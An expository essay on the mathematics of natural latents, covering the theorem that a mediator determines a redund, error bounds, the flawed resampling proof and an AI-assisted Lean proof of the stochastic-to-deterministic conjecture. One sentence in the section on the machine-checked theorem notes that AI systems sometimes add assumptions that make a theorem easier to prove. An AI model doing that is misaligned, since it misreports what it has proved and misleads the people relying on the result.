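For continuous views that are close to Gaussian, *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (2021) gives a usable limit. Suppose the joint entropy of the views is D bits lower than that of Gaussian views with the same variances and correlation. Then Cγ is at most D bits lower than in the Gaussian case and the mutual information is at most D bits higher, so the lower limit on the total redundancy error falls by at most 2D bits (own arithmetic). At a correlation of 0.9 and a D of 0.1 bits, an exact mediator has a total redundancy error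 of at least 0.73 bits, compared with 0.93 in the Gaussian case. If D is 0.5 bits instead, the limit falls below zero and excludes nothing.

The half-bit error also appears in Wentworth and Lorell's coin example. Carol initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, then flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. But the second batch doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, so it adds about 0.50 bits to what the first batch reveals about the bias (own arithmetic). She could instead use the median of the first batch, which records only whether most flips were heads. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median. That redundancy error is small, but the median's mediation error is about 2.9 bits, because the batches share about 3.9 bits and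 the median accounts for less than 1 of them (own arithmetic).

### When no useful natural latent exists

For Gaussian views, no latent meets the definition if the tolerance ε is below the balanced error. If ε is at least as large as the mutual information, even a constant latent meets the definition, so meeting it is uninformative. Only tolerances between these two values can identify a useful natural latent. The table shows how this range depends on the correlation (own arithmetic).

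| Correlation | Mutual information | Redundancy error per view with exact mediation | Smallest balanced error | Share of the dependence left unexplained at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.085 bits | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.18 bits | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits | 7% |
| 0.999 | 4.48 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, if a latent fully explains the dependence between the views, the uncertainty about it given either view exceeds the total information the views share. Even the best balanced latent leaves two fifths of the dependence unexplained, so it is hard to call it a useful shared concept. At 0.99, the balanced latent has a larger error in bits, but it accounts for 93% of the information the views share.

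This qualifies the gas example. If two equal portions give independent estimates of the temperature, adding the second halves the variance of the estimate, however large the portions are. The exact temperature therefore keeps a redundancy error of about half a bit per portion. Larger portions share more information about the temperature, so the error shrinks as a fraction of the total but not in bits. This means the exact temperature is not a nearly perfect natural latent for a theorem that needs ε close to zero, and the balanced error shows that rounding cannot bring all the errors close to zero either.

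The noisy table has no such limit. With 0.01% noise, the larger redundancy error of the block label is 0.0008 bits (own arithmetic), and it shrinks to zero as the noise does. The table's values fall into two groups with almost no probability of crossing between them, so a small error in a view rarely changes the label. Temperatures don't separate into groups like this, so wherever an agent draws the line between "warm" and "cool", some readings will fall close enough to it for the two thermometers to disagree.

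## Why a variable redundant across views is shared across agents

The two conditions on a natural latent involve only one agent's variable and the views. Wentworth and Lorell connect them to a second agent with a theorem they call "Mediator Determines Redund". A redund is a latent that meets the redundancy condition, and a mediator is one that meets the mediation condition. The theorem states that any mediator determines any redund over the same views, up to the sum of their errors.

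*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two views. Information that appears at both ends must have travelled through the pipe, so anyone who can see inside the pipe can find it there.

### The proof for two views

Let Λ be a mediator with I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε_med, and let Λ′ be a redund with H(Λ′|X1) ≤ ε1 and H(Λ′|X2) ≤ ε2. The proof takes four steps.

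1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1). The uncertainty about the redund given the mediator has a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain.
2. H(Λ′|Λ,X1) ≤ H(Λ′|X1) ≤ ε1. Knowing Λ as well as X1 cannot raise the average uncertainty about Λ′.
3. I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). The pair (Λ′, X2) has at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ alone, and the information in the pair is what X2 provides plus what Λ′ then adds.
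4. I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε_med by mediation, and I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ′|X2) ≤ ε2, because X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X2 left.

Together these give

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + ε1 ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same sum with diagrams. They start from a diagram in which Λ has an arrow to each view, with error ε_med. Their "Dangly Bit Lemma" lets them attach a copy of Λ′ to any variable that nearly determines it. Each copy adds its redundancy error to the total. They attach one copy to X1 and another to X2, then remove the views. In the resulting diagram, Λ has an arrow to each copy of Λ′, and the error is H(Λ′|Λ).

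In the valley, suppose again that the pond indicates the wrong season on one day in a hundred. Alice reads the season from the leaves, so her season has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.08 bits. Bob reads his season from the ice and also keeps the pressure band. Together these determine the whole south log, so they mediate exactly. By the theorem, Bob's uncertainty about Alice's season is at most 0.08 bits, which is also its actual value (own arithmetic).

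Steps 2 and 4 need the strict redundancy error, H(Λ′|Xi). If Λ′ contained random noise that neither view revealed, Bob could not compute that noise.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Because it is a redund, every other mediator nearly determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, up to the errors. Because it is also a mediator, it nearly determines every other redund, which makes it the largest redund.

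If two natural latents over the same views have errors of at most ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other, so each nearly determines the other. The table with 1% noise has at least three natural latents: the block label read from X1, the block label read from X2, and the hidden bit that selects the block. The theorem limits the uncertainty about X1's label to 0.045 bits given either of the others. The actual uncertainty is 0.025 bits given the hidden bit and 0.045 bits given X2's label. The second value equals the limit, so the limit cannot be lowered in general (own arithmetic).

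Alice can bound how uncertain other agents will be about her latent, even if she has never met them. If her latent has redundancy errors ε1 and ε2, and Bob's latents mediate to within ε_B, then he has at most ε_B + ε1 + ε2 bits of uncertainty about her latent. Her latent is therefore approximately a coarsening of his latents, whatever else they contain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. Suppose the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a future theory introduces latents that explain all the dependence between them. A natural latent over those parts will then still be computable in the new theory, much as Newtonian gravity reappears as a limit of general relativity.

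This guarantee does not require Alice's own latent to satisfy the mediation condition. In another of their examples, the views are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and any one patch reveals the bicycle's colour. Any model that explains the dependence between the patches must therefore determine the colour, even though the colour leaves much of that dependence unexplained. Alice's mediation condition is still needed to rule out constants, which every agent can compute.

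### Why only redundant latents carry the guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails for a latent without redundancy. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, so the assumptions allow Bob to use one as his latent. Bob can then compute Alice's latent only if it is a function of X1. He could also have used a copy of X2, so the guarantee requires her latent to be a function of X2 as well, which is the redundancy condition.

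When redundancy holds only approximately, the necessary bound on Alice's redundancy errors is twice the sufficient bound given by the theorem (own arithmetic). Suppose Alice wants any Bob whose latent mediates exactly to have at most δ bits of uncertainty about her latent. Each of her redundancy errors must then be at most δ, and the theorem guarantees the result if each is at most δ/2.

The converse also shows why a natural latent is the best variable Alice can guarantee to all such agents. Any variable she can guarantee them must be a redund, and her natural latent nearly determines every redund, so any such variable is approximately a coarsening of her natural latent.

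Alice arguably need not worry about a Bob whose only latent is a copy of the north log, since he would be a strange agent. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". Alice might be able to guarantee more if she knew that Bob's latents were compact, or that he learned them in a particular way. But she would then need a theory of how agents choose their latents, which the theorem does not require.

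The theorem guarantees that this Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the function that computes hers from his could be very hard to find or run. If the views are photographs and his latent is a copy of one of them, that function has to recognize her concept in raw pixels. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

### Coin flips and die rolls

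In Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the bias is an exact mediator, and the median of the first batch is a redund with errors of 0 and 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger error twice, which gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median given the bias. They leave it as an exercise to halve this bound by tracking the two errors separately, as the proof above does. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits (own arithmetic).

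The exact bias cannot serve as the redundant variable here, because its redundancy error is infinite. It can serve as the mediator, because the theorem does not limit the mediator's entropy. We can therefore translate from the bias to the median, but not from the median to the bias. Someone who knows only that most flips were heads still knows little about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that when each of the 1,000 die rolls is a separate view, any 999 of them still give nearly the same estimate of the bias. The bias therefore meets a weaker redundancy condition, in which all the views but one determine the latent, whichever one is left out. Wentworth and Lorell warn that their error bound grows with the number of views. It grows because, for an exact mediator, repeating the steps of the proof once per view gives a bound equal to the sum of the errors from leaving out each view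 in turn (own arithmetic).

Suppose the die's chance of landing on an even number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Λ′ records whether at least 500 of the 1,000 rolls are even. Someone who has seen 999 rolls is unsure about Λ′ only if exactly 499 of them were even. This has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 0.001 bits. Although each such error is small, a thousand of them add up to 1 bit, which is the whole entropy of Λ′, so the bound is useless.

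If the first 500 rolls are one view and the last 500 are the other, each view leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. That error is about forty times the error for a single missing roll, but the bound adds only two of them, giving 0.082 bits. The actual uncertainty about Λ′ given the bias is 0.041 bits (own arithmetic).

Grouping also weakens the condition on the second agent's latents, which need to explain only the dependence between the two halves, not within each half. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* has a similar factor of n in a different bound, and also suggests working with a few variables at a time.

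### From bits to mistakes

Bob can translate Alice's latent by guessing its most likely value given his own latents. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) shows that this guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy, in bits, of Alice's latent given Bob's. Alfréd Rényi had earlier proved a version without the factor of one half. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) also credits the tighter bound to Baladová and to Chu and Chueh.

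If only two values are possible, with probabilities p ≤ ½ and 1−p, the best guess is wrong with probability p. The entropy is a concave function of p that rises from 0 bits at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = ½, so it is at least 2p in that range. The probability of error is therefore at most half the entropy in bits.

Hellman and Raviv extend this to more values one at a time. They merge the most likely value with one other. The result for one value fewer implies that the truth lies outside the merged pair with probability at most half the entropy of the merged distribution. The two-value result implies that the truth is the less likely member of the pair with probability at most half the entropy that merging removed. These two entropies add up to the entropy of the original distribution, which proves the bound.

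The bound is exact if Bob is always either certain or considers two values equally likely. For example, if a south log is blank on one day in a thousand, its reader has 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the season and guesses wrong once in 2,000 days on average. Usually the bound overstates the risk, as the table shows (own arithmetic, apart from the 0.058 bits).

| Alice's latent | Bob's latent | Uncertainty allowed by the theorem | Actual uncertainty | Resulting limit on wrong guesses | Actual wrong guesses |
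|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| median of Carol's first batch | coin's bias | 0.058 bits | 0.041 bits | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| block label from X1, 1% noise | block label from X2 | 0.045 bits | 0.045 bits | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| block label from X1, 1% noise | hidden bit | 0.045 bits | 0.025 bits | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| season from the leaves, pond wrong 1% of the time | season from the ice | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits | 4.0% | 1% |

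When the uncertainty H is above 1 bit, the bound that a guess is right with probability at least 2^(−H) is stronger than the Hellman–Raviv bound, which limits the error to half the entropy. Santhi and Vardy give the example of M equally likely values in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*. Half the entropy is then ½ log M, which exceeds 1 when M is above 4 and so rules nothing out, while their bound gives the exact error of (M−1)/M. Below 1 bit the Hellman–Raviv bound is better, but by a factor of less than 1.4.

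Both bounds are averages, and the mistakes may be concentrated in a few situations. In Carol's case, almost all of them occur when the coin is close to fair. If the bias is exactly one half, the best guess at the median is wrong about half the time, however small the average error is.

### If the agents' predictions differ

The proof uses a single probability distribution over the views and both latents, but Alice and Bob have separate models. One can combine the models by drawing the views from the distribution they agree on, then drawing Alice's latent using her model and Bob's using his. This construction fits a case in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, where two agents receive the same spreadsheet and build their models independently, so only the data connect one agent's latents with the other's. The theorem does not need the separate draws, since the four steps hold for any joint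 distribution that matches both models (own arithmetic).

If the agents' predictions differ, no joint distribution can match both models, so the proof does not apply. For example, the forecaster treats the valley's two logs as unrelated. The forecaster's model has no dependence to explain, so a constant mediates perfectly between the logs and the model need not include the season. Alice's season is still an exact redund in her own model, but she cannot infer anything about the forecaster's model from that.

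Wentworth and Lorell make this premise less demanding by requiring agreement only on the chosen views. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes this agreement plausible with a scenario in which Alice and Bob find that their odds are roughly the same whenever they try to set up a bet. Alice may attribute some numbers to rolls of a biased die while Bob uses a complicated neural network, yet neither sees a profitable bet. But the theorem assumes more than rough agreement, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a case where predictions that are close in KL divergence have completely different natural latents.

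### If they divide the world differently

Suppose Bob files the valley's records by subject instead of by place. One of his logs covers the trees and the pond, and the other covers the rain and the wind. He assigns the same probability as Alice to every combination of entries. But the season affects only his first log, so his two logs are independent and he needs no latent to mediate between them. A constant is therefore an exact natural latent under his division, whereas the season is one under Alice's. Under Alice's division, Bob's empty set of latents has a mediation error of 1 bit, which is the full entropy of the season.

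Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into views, but the theorem requires only one suitable pair of views. Bob may divide the world differently for other purposes, as long as his latents also mediate between the views in that pair. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world that have natural latents between them and use words for those latents.

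Some processes have a natural division into views. In another of their examples, a system changes randomly at each step, and each state depends only on the one before. Over a long enough period, part of the state almost certainly stays the same, and the rest mixes so thoroughly that its final value no longer depends on its starting value. If the views are the states at the start and end of the period, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent.

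Wentworth makes the broader empirical claim that people can pick chunks of the world so that a small summary of each chunk contains the information relevant far away from it. He argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. This supports the idea that good divisions exist, but two agents could each find good ones without having any in common.

### If the second agent's latents do not mediate

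Mediation fails for Frank, whose only latent is the cloud type. That latent leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained, so the theorem limits his uncertainty about the season to at most 1 bit, and his actual uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. Smaller failures of mediation allow less translation error, because each bit of dependence that an agent's latents leave unexplained adds at most one bit to that error.

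Wentworth and Lorell defend the premise by saying that people typically aim to satisfy it when they build a generative model. It requires only that the views be independent in Bob's own model once his latents are fixed, so he can be wrong about what really causes the observations.

They also give informal reasons to expect natural latents in systems that nobody designed to have them. An optimized system that predicts some observations from others with limited capacity tends to keep the smallest variable that mediates between them. One that must tolerate the loss of any single input tends to track information that all its inputs reveal. They present both claims as intuitions, not theorems.

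The argument about limited capacity becomes more exact for a predictor that reads X1, keeps some summary of it, and forecasts X2 from the summary alone. Its average loss in bits, relative to the best possible forecasts from all of X1, is at least the dependence between X1 and X2 that the summary leaves unexplained (own arithmetic). If the loss is small, the summary therefore nearly mediates between X1 and X2, whether or not the predictor contains anything its designer would call a latent. Suppose a clerk in the valley reads the north log and passes a short note to a colleague, who forecasts the south log. If the forecasts are as good as they would be with the whole north log, the note must determine the season. If they are worse by 0.1 bits a day, someone who reads the note has at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the season.

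## From a noisy shared variable to an actual partition

The translation theorem uses the strict redundancy error, H(Λ|Xi), so it gives no useful guarantee for a latent that contains its own random noise. Suppose Alice's latent for each day consists of the season and the result of a coin she flips in private. The two logs are independent given the season, and remain so given the coin as well, so her latent mediates exactly. Once someone has read one log, the other adds nothing about the season or the coin, so the weaker redundancy errors, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), are both zero. But the logs carry no information about the coin, so a reader of both still has 1 bit of uncertainty about her latent, which is therefore not a coarsening of either log, or even of the two together.

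A latent is a stochastic natural latent to within ε bits when its mediation error and both weaker redundancy errors are at most ε. It is a deterministic natural latent to within ε bits when its mediation error and both strict redundancy errors are at most ε. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, but some stochastic ones, such as Alice's season and coin, are not deterministic.

In the March 2025 version of the main paper, Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that once Bob's latents are known, hers gives no further information about the views. A latent made up of the season and her coin passes this test, because Bob's season already gives all the information about the logs that her latent does. In the September version, they ask for a stronger relation, in which her latent is a function of his. Bob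 must then be able to work out its value, which he cannot do if it includes her coin.

### Removing the noise

If a stochastic natural latent has no errors, removing its noise is easy. By the argument used for the Gács–Körner theorem, its distribution given the views is the same for every pair of values within a connected component of the views' graph. The latent therefore depends on the views only through the component label, and everything else in it is noise. The label also explains all the dependence that the latent explained, so it is an exact deterministic natural latent. In Alice's case, replacing the latent with the label discards the coin and keeps the season.

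With approximate latents, the noise may not be a separate part she can discard. If her latent is the bias of a coin and each view is a batch of flips, the later digits of the bias are mostly noise, but rounding them off also raises the mediation error.

In the two-thermometer example, replacing the best stochastic latent with a partition can double the total error. As the thermometers' correlation approaches 1, the best stochastic latent has three errors of 0.21 bits each, for a total of 0.62 bits. If Alice instead rounds the first reading into equal-width bins, the best bin width is about 3.6 times the standard deviation of one reading given the other. The rounded reading then has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.72 bits and a mediation error of 0.53 bits, for a total of 1.25 bits (own arithmetic).

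A function of the two views partitions the possible pairs of observations into groups. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, some partition is a deterministic natural latent with errors of a similar size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and suggested that errors two or three times as large would be acceptable. The factor had to be the same for all distributions, however many values the views could take.

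### Resampling and the factor of 9

They announced their own proof, with a factor of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025. The first half of the proof makes one redundancy error exactly zero by resampling. Alice discards the value of Λ and draws a new one, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X2. Because she used only X2 to draw Λ′, the other view adds no information about Λ′ once X2 is known.

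The other redundancy error also has to stay small. Intuitively it should, because Λ contains only information that both views have, so a value drawn from one view should relate to the other in much the same way as the original did. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed to prove this. If both of Λ's redundancy errors are at most ε, the remaining error of Λ′ was supposed to be at most 9ε. The argument had three steps:

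1. Dilute the latent by replacing it with a blank on most occasions, chosen at random. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace each KL divergence with a second-order approximation, which is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance. This distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
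3. Get from one distribution to the other in three hops, each with an average length of at most √ε in suitable units. The whole journey is then at most 3√ε long, and squaring it gives 9ε.

The second half of the proof considers latents that Alice draws from X2 alone, where she cannot reduce one remaining error without increasing another. Calculus shows that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same value of X2, they imply the same probabilities for X1, so she can merge them without raising any error. After all such mergers, each value of X2 goes with only one value of the latent, so the latent partitions the values of X2. This half requires a latent with one redundancy error of zero, so it depends on resampling.

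### The invalid step

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they instead worked through the published proof, hoping to improve its factor, and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours.

The second-order approximation is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities of each outcome is close to 1. Dilution shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their difference becomes small but their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the true distribution makes a rare outcome 100 times as likely as the other distribution does. The KL divergence then stays about 2.2 times as large as the approximation (own arithmetic), however small dilution makes the two probabilities. This factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

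Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the resampling claim itself. It puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, and resampling produces an error more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. They calculated it with high-precision arithmetic because ordinary arithmetic had occasionally given them rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had found similar cases in their own numerical searches but had taken them for numerical error. Cases in which the ratio grows without limit soon appeared in the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, so the claim fails however large the constant is.

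A simpler case with two alarm logs shows how this happens (own arithmetic). On almost every day both logs record "quiet". On one day in a million both record "alarm", and on another day in a million only the south log does. Alice's latent is a copy of the north log. The south log determines this latent except when it records "alarm", and then the latent is equally likely to be "quiet" or "alarm". The redundancy error for the south log is therefore two millionths of a bit, and the other two errors are zero.

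Now Alice resamples from the south log, so on each southern alarm day her new latent has an even chance of being "alarm". Sometimes it will be "alarm" when the north log is "quiet". The probability of that is about one in two million given only the north log, but one in two given the south log as well. The south log therefore adds a lot of information about the new latent on these rare days. The redundancy error that was zero is now 5.1 times the original error of two millionths of a bit. The ratio passes 9 when each kind of alarm day occurs less than once in about 50 billion days, and it keeps rising as the alarms become rarer.

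Resampling from the north log would be harmless here because that log determines the latent. But if Alice added a second, independent pair of alarm logs with the roles of north and south reversed, neither choice would be safe. In both versions, her original latent was already a partition with small errors, so the example rules out the method of proof but is not evidence against the conjecture.

### Looking for another proof

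After checking the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect the theorem that a mediator determines a redund, because the theorem's proof starts from strict redundancy errors and does not use resampling. But they could no longer be sure that working only with deterministic latents loses little generality.

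One response was to measure the errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved that resampling approximately preserves both conditions under this measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so an outcome that one distribution makes extremely unlikely cannot dominate it the way it can dominate a KL divergence. The original conjecture remained open because its errors are KL divergences.

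Gillen and Harwood kept the original measure and looked at the simplest partitions: a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. Their total errors are I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that the best partition's total error is therefore never larger than the smallest of these three. For two noisy copies of a fair bit, a copy of either variable is the best partition when mismatches are rare, and the constant is best when they are common. The switch happens at a mismatch rate of 11%, where each has a total error of half a bit (own arithmetic).

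They hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of that smallest number. A reader's counterexample shows that this bound fails. Suppose each view is a string of 2k random bits, the first k bits are the same in both strings, and the rest are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but the mutual information and both conditional entropies are k bits each. A general proof must therefore find partitions that keep part of a view and discard the rest.

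Gillen and Harwood's numerical searches were more encouraging. When each view had two values, the best partition's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's. With three values each, the worst reliable ratios were around 1.79. They cautioned that the search can get stuck in local optima, which are common in larger tables. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

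### The machine-checked theorem

It took less than a year. In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting large language models to formalize and prove the conjecture. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for any two views with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

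I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of the partition, with strict redundancy errors, and the right side contains the total error of the stochastic latent. The same Γ works for every Λ. C does not depend on the distribution or on the number of values, which the smoothness theorem for noisy tables could not offer.

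Lorell's first proof had C = 1771. A participant in the discussion working with Anthropic's Claude Fable model reduced it to 698, and the most recent reduction posted there brought it to 96. Lorell's numerical tests suggested that the best possible constant is about 1.84, but another participant has since claimed a lower bound of 1.948. If the best possible constant is close to 2, then 96 is still almost fifty times larger than necessary.

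The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. The two can differ because AI systems sometimes add assumptions that make a theorem easier. The best evidence that they match comes from a participant who had formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. This participant connected Lorell's proof to that version and ran the result through a checker designed to withstand attempts to fool Lean. Another reader inspected the main statement and its definitions and found them correct.

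In a separate check of the 698 bound, an instance of Claude Opus 5, whose comments a participant posted, reported that it rebuilt the proof from a clean copy and found no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms. It also noted that the repository's main theorem still had the constant 1771 then, and that 698 was in a separate result.

A participant using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has extended the theorem to any number of views, again in Lean, with a bound that depends on that number. The extension covers strong redundancy (any single view is enough to determine the latent), weak redundancy (it takes all the views but one), and the cases in between.

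Lorell said his proof was unfit to write out in prose, and he still wants a constructive one. The theorem shows that a good partition exists, but Alice would still have to search for it, and the number of possible partitions grows very quickly with the number of values.

### What the constant is worth

The theorem is informative only when C times the stochastic error is smaller than the mutual information between the views, which is the total error of a constant latent. The table shows what this requires, by my own arithmetic.

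| Constant | Guaranteed total error of the partition if the stochastic total is 0.001 bits | Stochastic total below which the theorem beats a constant latent, if the views share 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 1.77 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| 698 | 0.70 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| 96 | 0.096 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 1.95 (claimed lower bound on C) | 0.002 bits | 0.51 bits |

In the four-by-four table with 1% noise, the hidden bit that selects the block has a total stochastic error of 0.040 bits. Even with C = 96, the theorem then guarantees only a partition with a total error below 3.9 bits, which is weaker than the 0.955 bits a constant achieves. Yet the block label read from X1 is a partition with a total error of just 0.045 bits. The bound obtained from the hidden bit is lower than a constant's error only when the views indicate different blocks less than about once in 1,000 observations, or about once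 in 27,000 with C = 1771 (own arithmetic).

When the stochastic error is small enough, the partition can replace the noisy latent in the translation theorem. Suppose Alice's latent has a total error of 0.001 bits and Bob's latents mediate exactly. With C = 96, Bob's uncertainty about the partition is at most 0.096 bits, so he guesses its value wrongly at most 4.8% of the time. With C = 1771, the limit was 1.77 bits, which is uninformative for a yes-or-no variable because its uncertainty can never exceed 1 bit (own arithmetic).

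The partition Γ also keeps nearly all the information that Alice's latent Λ has about the views. Let ε be Λ's total error. Because Γ nearly mediates, the information that Λ still has about the views once Γ is known is at most Γ's mediation error plus Λ's two weaker redundancy errors, a sum of at most (C+1)ε. Because Λ nearly mediates and Γ is nearly redundant, the uncertainty about Γ given Λ is also at most (C+1)ε. If ε is small enough, Γ is therefore approximately Λ with the noise removed (own arithmetic).

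The original bounty limited each error separately rather than their sum. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem bounds each of the partition's errors by 3Cε. With C = 96, that bound is 288ε (own arithmetic), far above the hoped-for 2ε or 3ε.

### Fixing the mediation error

Bounding the sum of the errors allows the partition to have a larger mediation error than the stochastic latent and make up for it in its redundancy error. One participant wanted a stronger theorem, in which the partition explains at least as much of the dependence as the latent and has a redundancy error at most a constant times the latent's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, and the participant accepted it.

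Take only the leaves and the ice from the valley's logs, with the pond indicating the wrong season on one day in a hundred. The views are then a fair bit and a noisy copy of it. They share 0.92 bits, and each leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. Let Alice's latent reveal what the leaves show with probability λ, independently each day, and be blank otherwise. Its errors are:

- I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1−λ) × 0.92 bits, because the dependence remains unexplained on blank days.
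- I(Λ;X1|X2) = λ × 0.08 bits, because the leaves add information about the latent only when it isn't blank.
- I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, because given the leaves, only the random blanking affects the latent.

A constant partition explains none of the 0.92 bits, so it fails to meet the required mediation error, however small λ is. Every other partition has a total redundancy error of at least 0.08 bits. If the four possible pairs of observations are placed at the corners of a square, so that neighbouring corners share the value of one view, any non-constant partition must separate at least two of the four pairs of neighbours. Each separation adds 0.04 bits, because someone who sees only the shared value can't be sure which group the observation belongs to. A copy of the leaves achieves this minimum.

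The acceptable partition with the lowest redundancy error therefore has 1/λ times the redundancy error of Alice's latent. If she records the leaves on one day in a hundred, the ratio is 100, and it grows without bound as λ shrinks. This problem does not arise for the sum of the errors. At λ = 0.01, her latent's errors total 0.91 bits, almost all of it unexplained dependence, while those of a copy of the leaves total 0.08 bits (own arithmetic).

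The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can switch at random between two partitions, here a copy of the leaves and a constant, and so achieve any mixture of their errors, which a single partition cannot do. The failure depends on allowing the partition no extra mediation error. If it is allowed η more bits, the constant becomes acceptable once λ is at most η/0.92, so for these latents the ratio cannot exceed 0.92/η. The counterexample also does not rule out a theorem that gives the mediation error a different weight in the sum, but the published proof covers only equal weights.

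## When the two agents' predictions differ

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the views, but real agents at best assign nearly the same probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, shows that a small KL divergence between two agents' predictions does not guarantee that their natural latents are nearly equal.

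### A channel that copies or scrambles

A channel takes in a message X1 of a million random bits and outputs another million bits, X2. Either the channel copies, so that X2 equals X1, or it scrambles, so that X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Alice is almost sure that it copies, and Bob is almost sure that it scrambles. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

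If the channel copies, each pair in which the output matches the input has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). Alice gives such a pair almost exactly that probability. Bob gives it a probability 2⁻⁵⁰ times as large, because a scrambled output has a negligible chance of matching by luck. A matching pair is therefore 50 bits of evidence for Alice's predictions over Bob's. She expects a match almost every time, so the divergence from her distribution to his is about 50 bits. The divergence from his distribution to hers is also about 50 bits, because he expects a mismatch almost every time and a mismatched pair is 50 bits of evidence for his predictions over hers.

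X1 is an excellent natural latent for Alice. It mediates exactly and is a function of the first view. The second view also reveals it unless the channel scrambles, which Alice gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Scrambling would leave a million bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about a billionth of a bit. A constant is just as good for Bob. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the mutual information between input and output, which is also about a billionth of a bit under his model. Yet Alice's latent has a million bits of information about the views, and Bob can't reconstruct any of it from his constant alone.

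For a message of N bits and a small probability of 2^(−M), the errors are about N × 2^(−M) bits, the divergence is about M bits, and the gap between the latents is N bits. (The post gives the general divergence as 2^(−M), but its calculation yields M.) With M fixed at 50, a longer message widens the gap without changing the divergence, so no bound on the gap proportional to the divergence can hold.

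This problem and the loss of the common part under 1% noise both come from mixing in a little of another distribution, and *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes them as essentially the same. But the relaxed definition solves only the noise problem. The block label stays approximately natural in the noisy table, whereas here the two latents are approximately natural and still completely different.

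### One latent for both hypotheses

A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that realistic agents would derive a single latent from a mixture like this. People torn between two incompatible theories usually keep a separate set of concepts for each theory and assign each theory a probability of being right.

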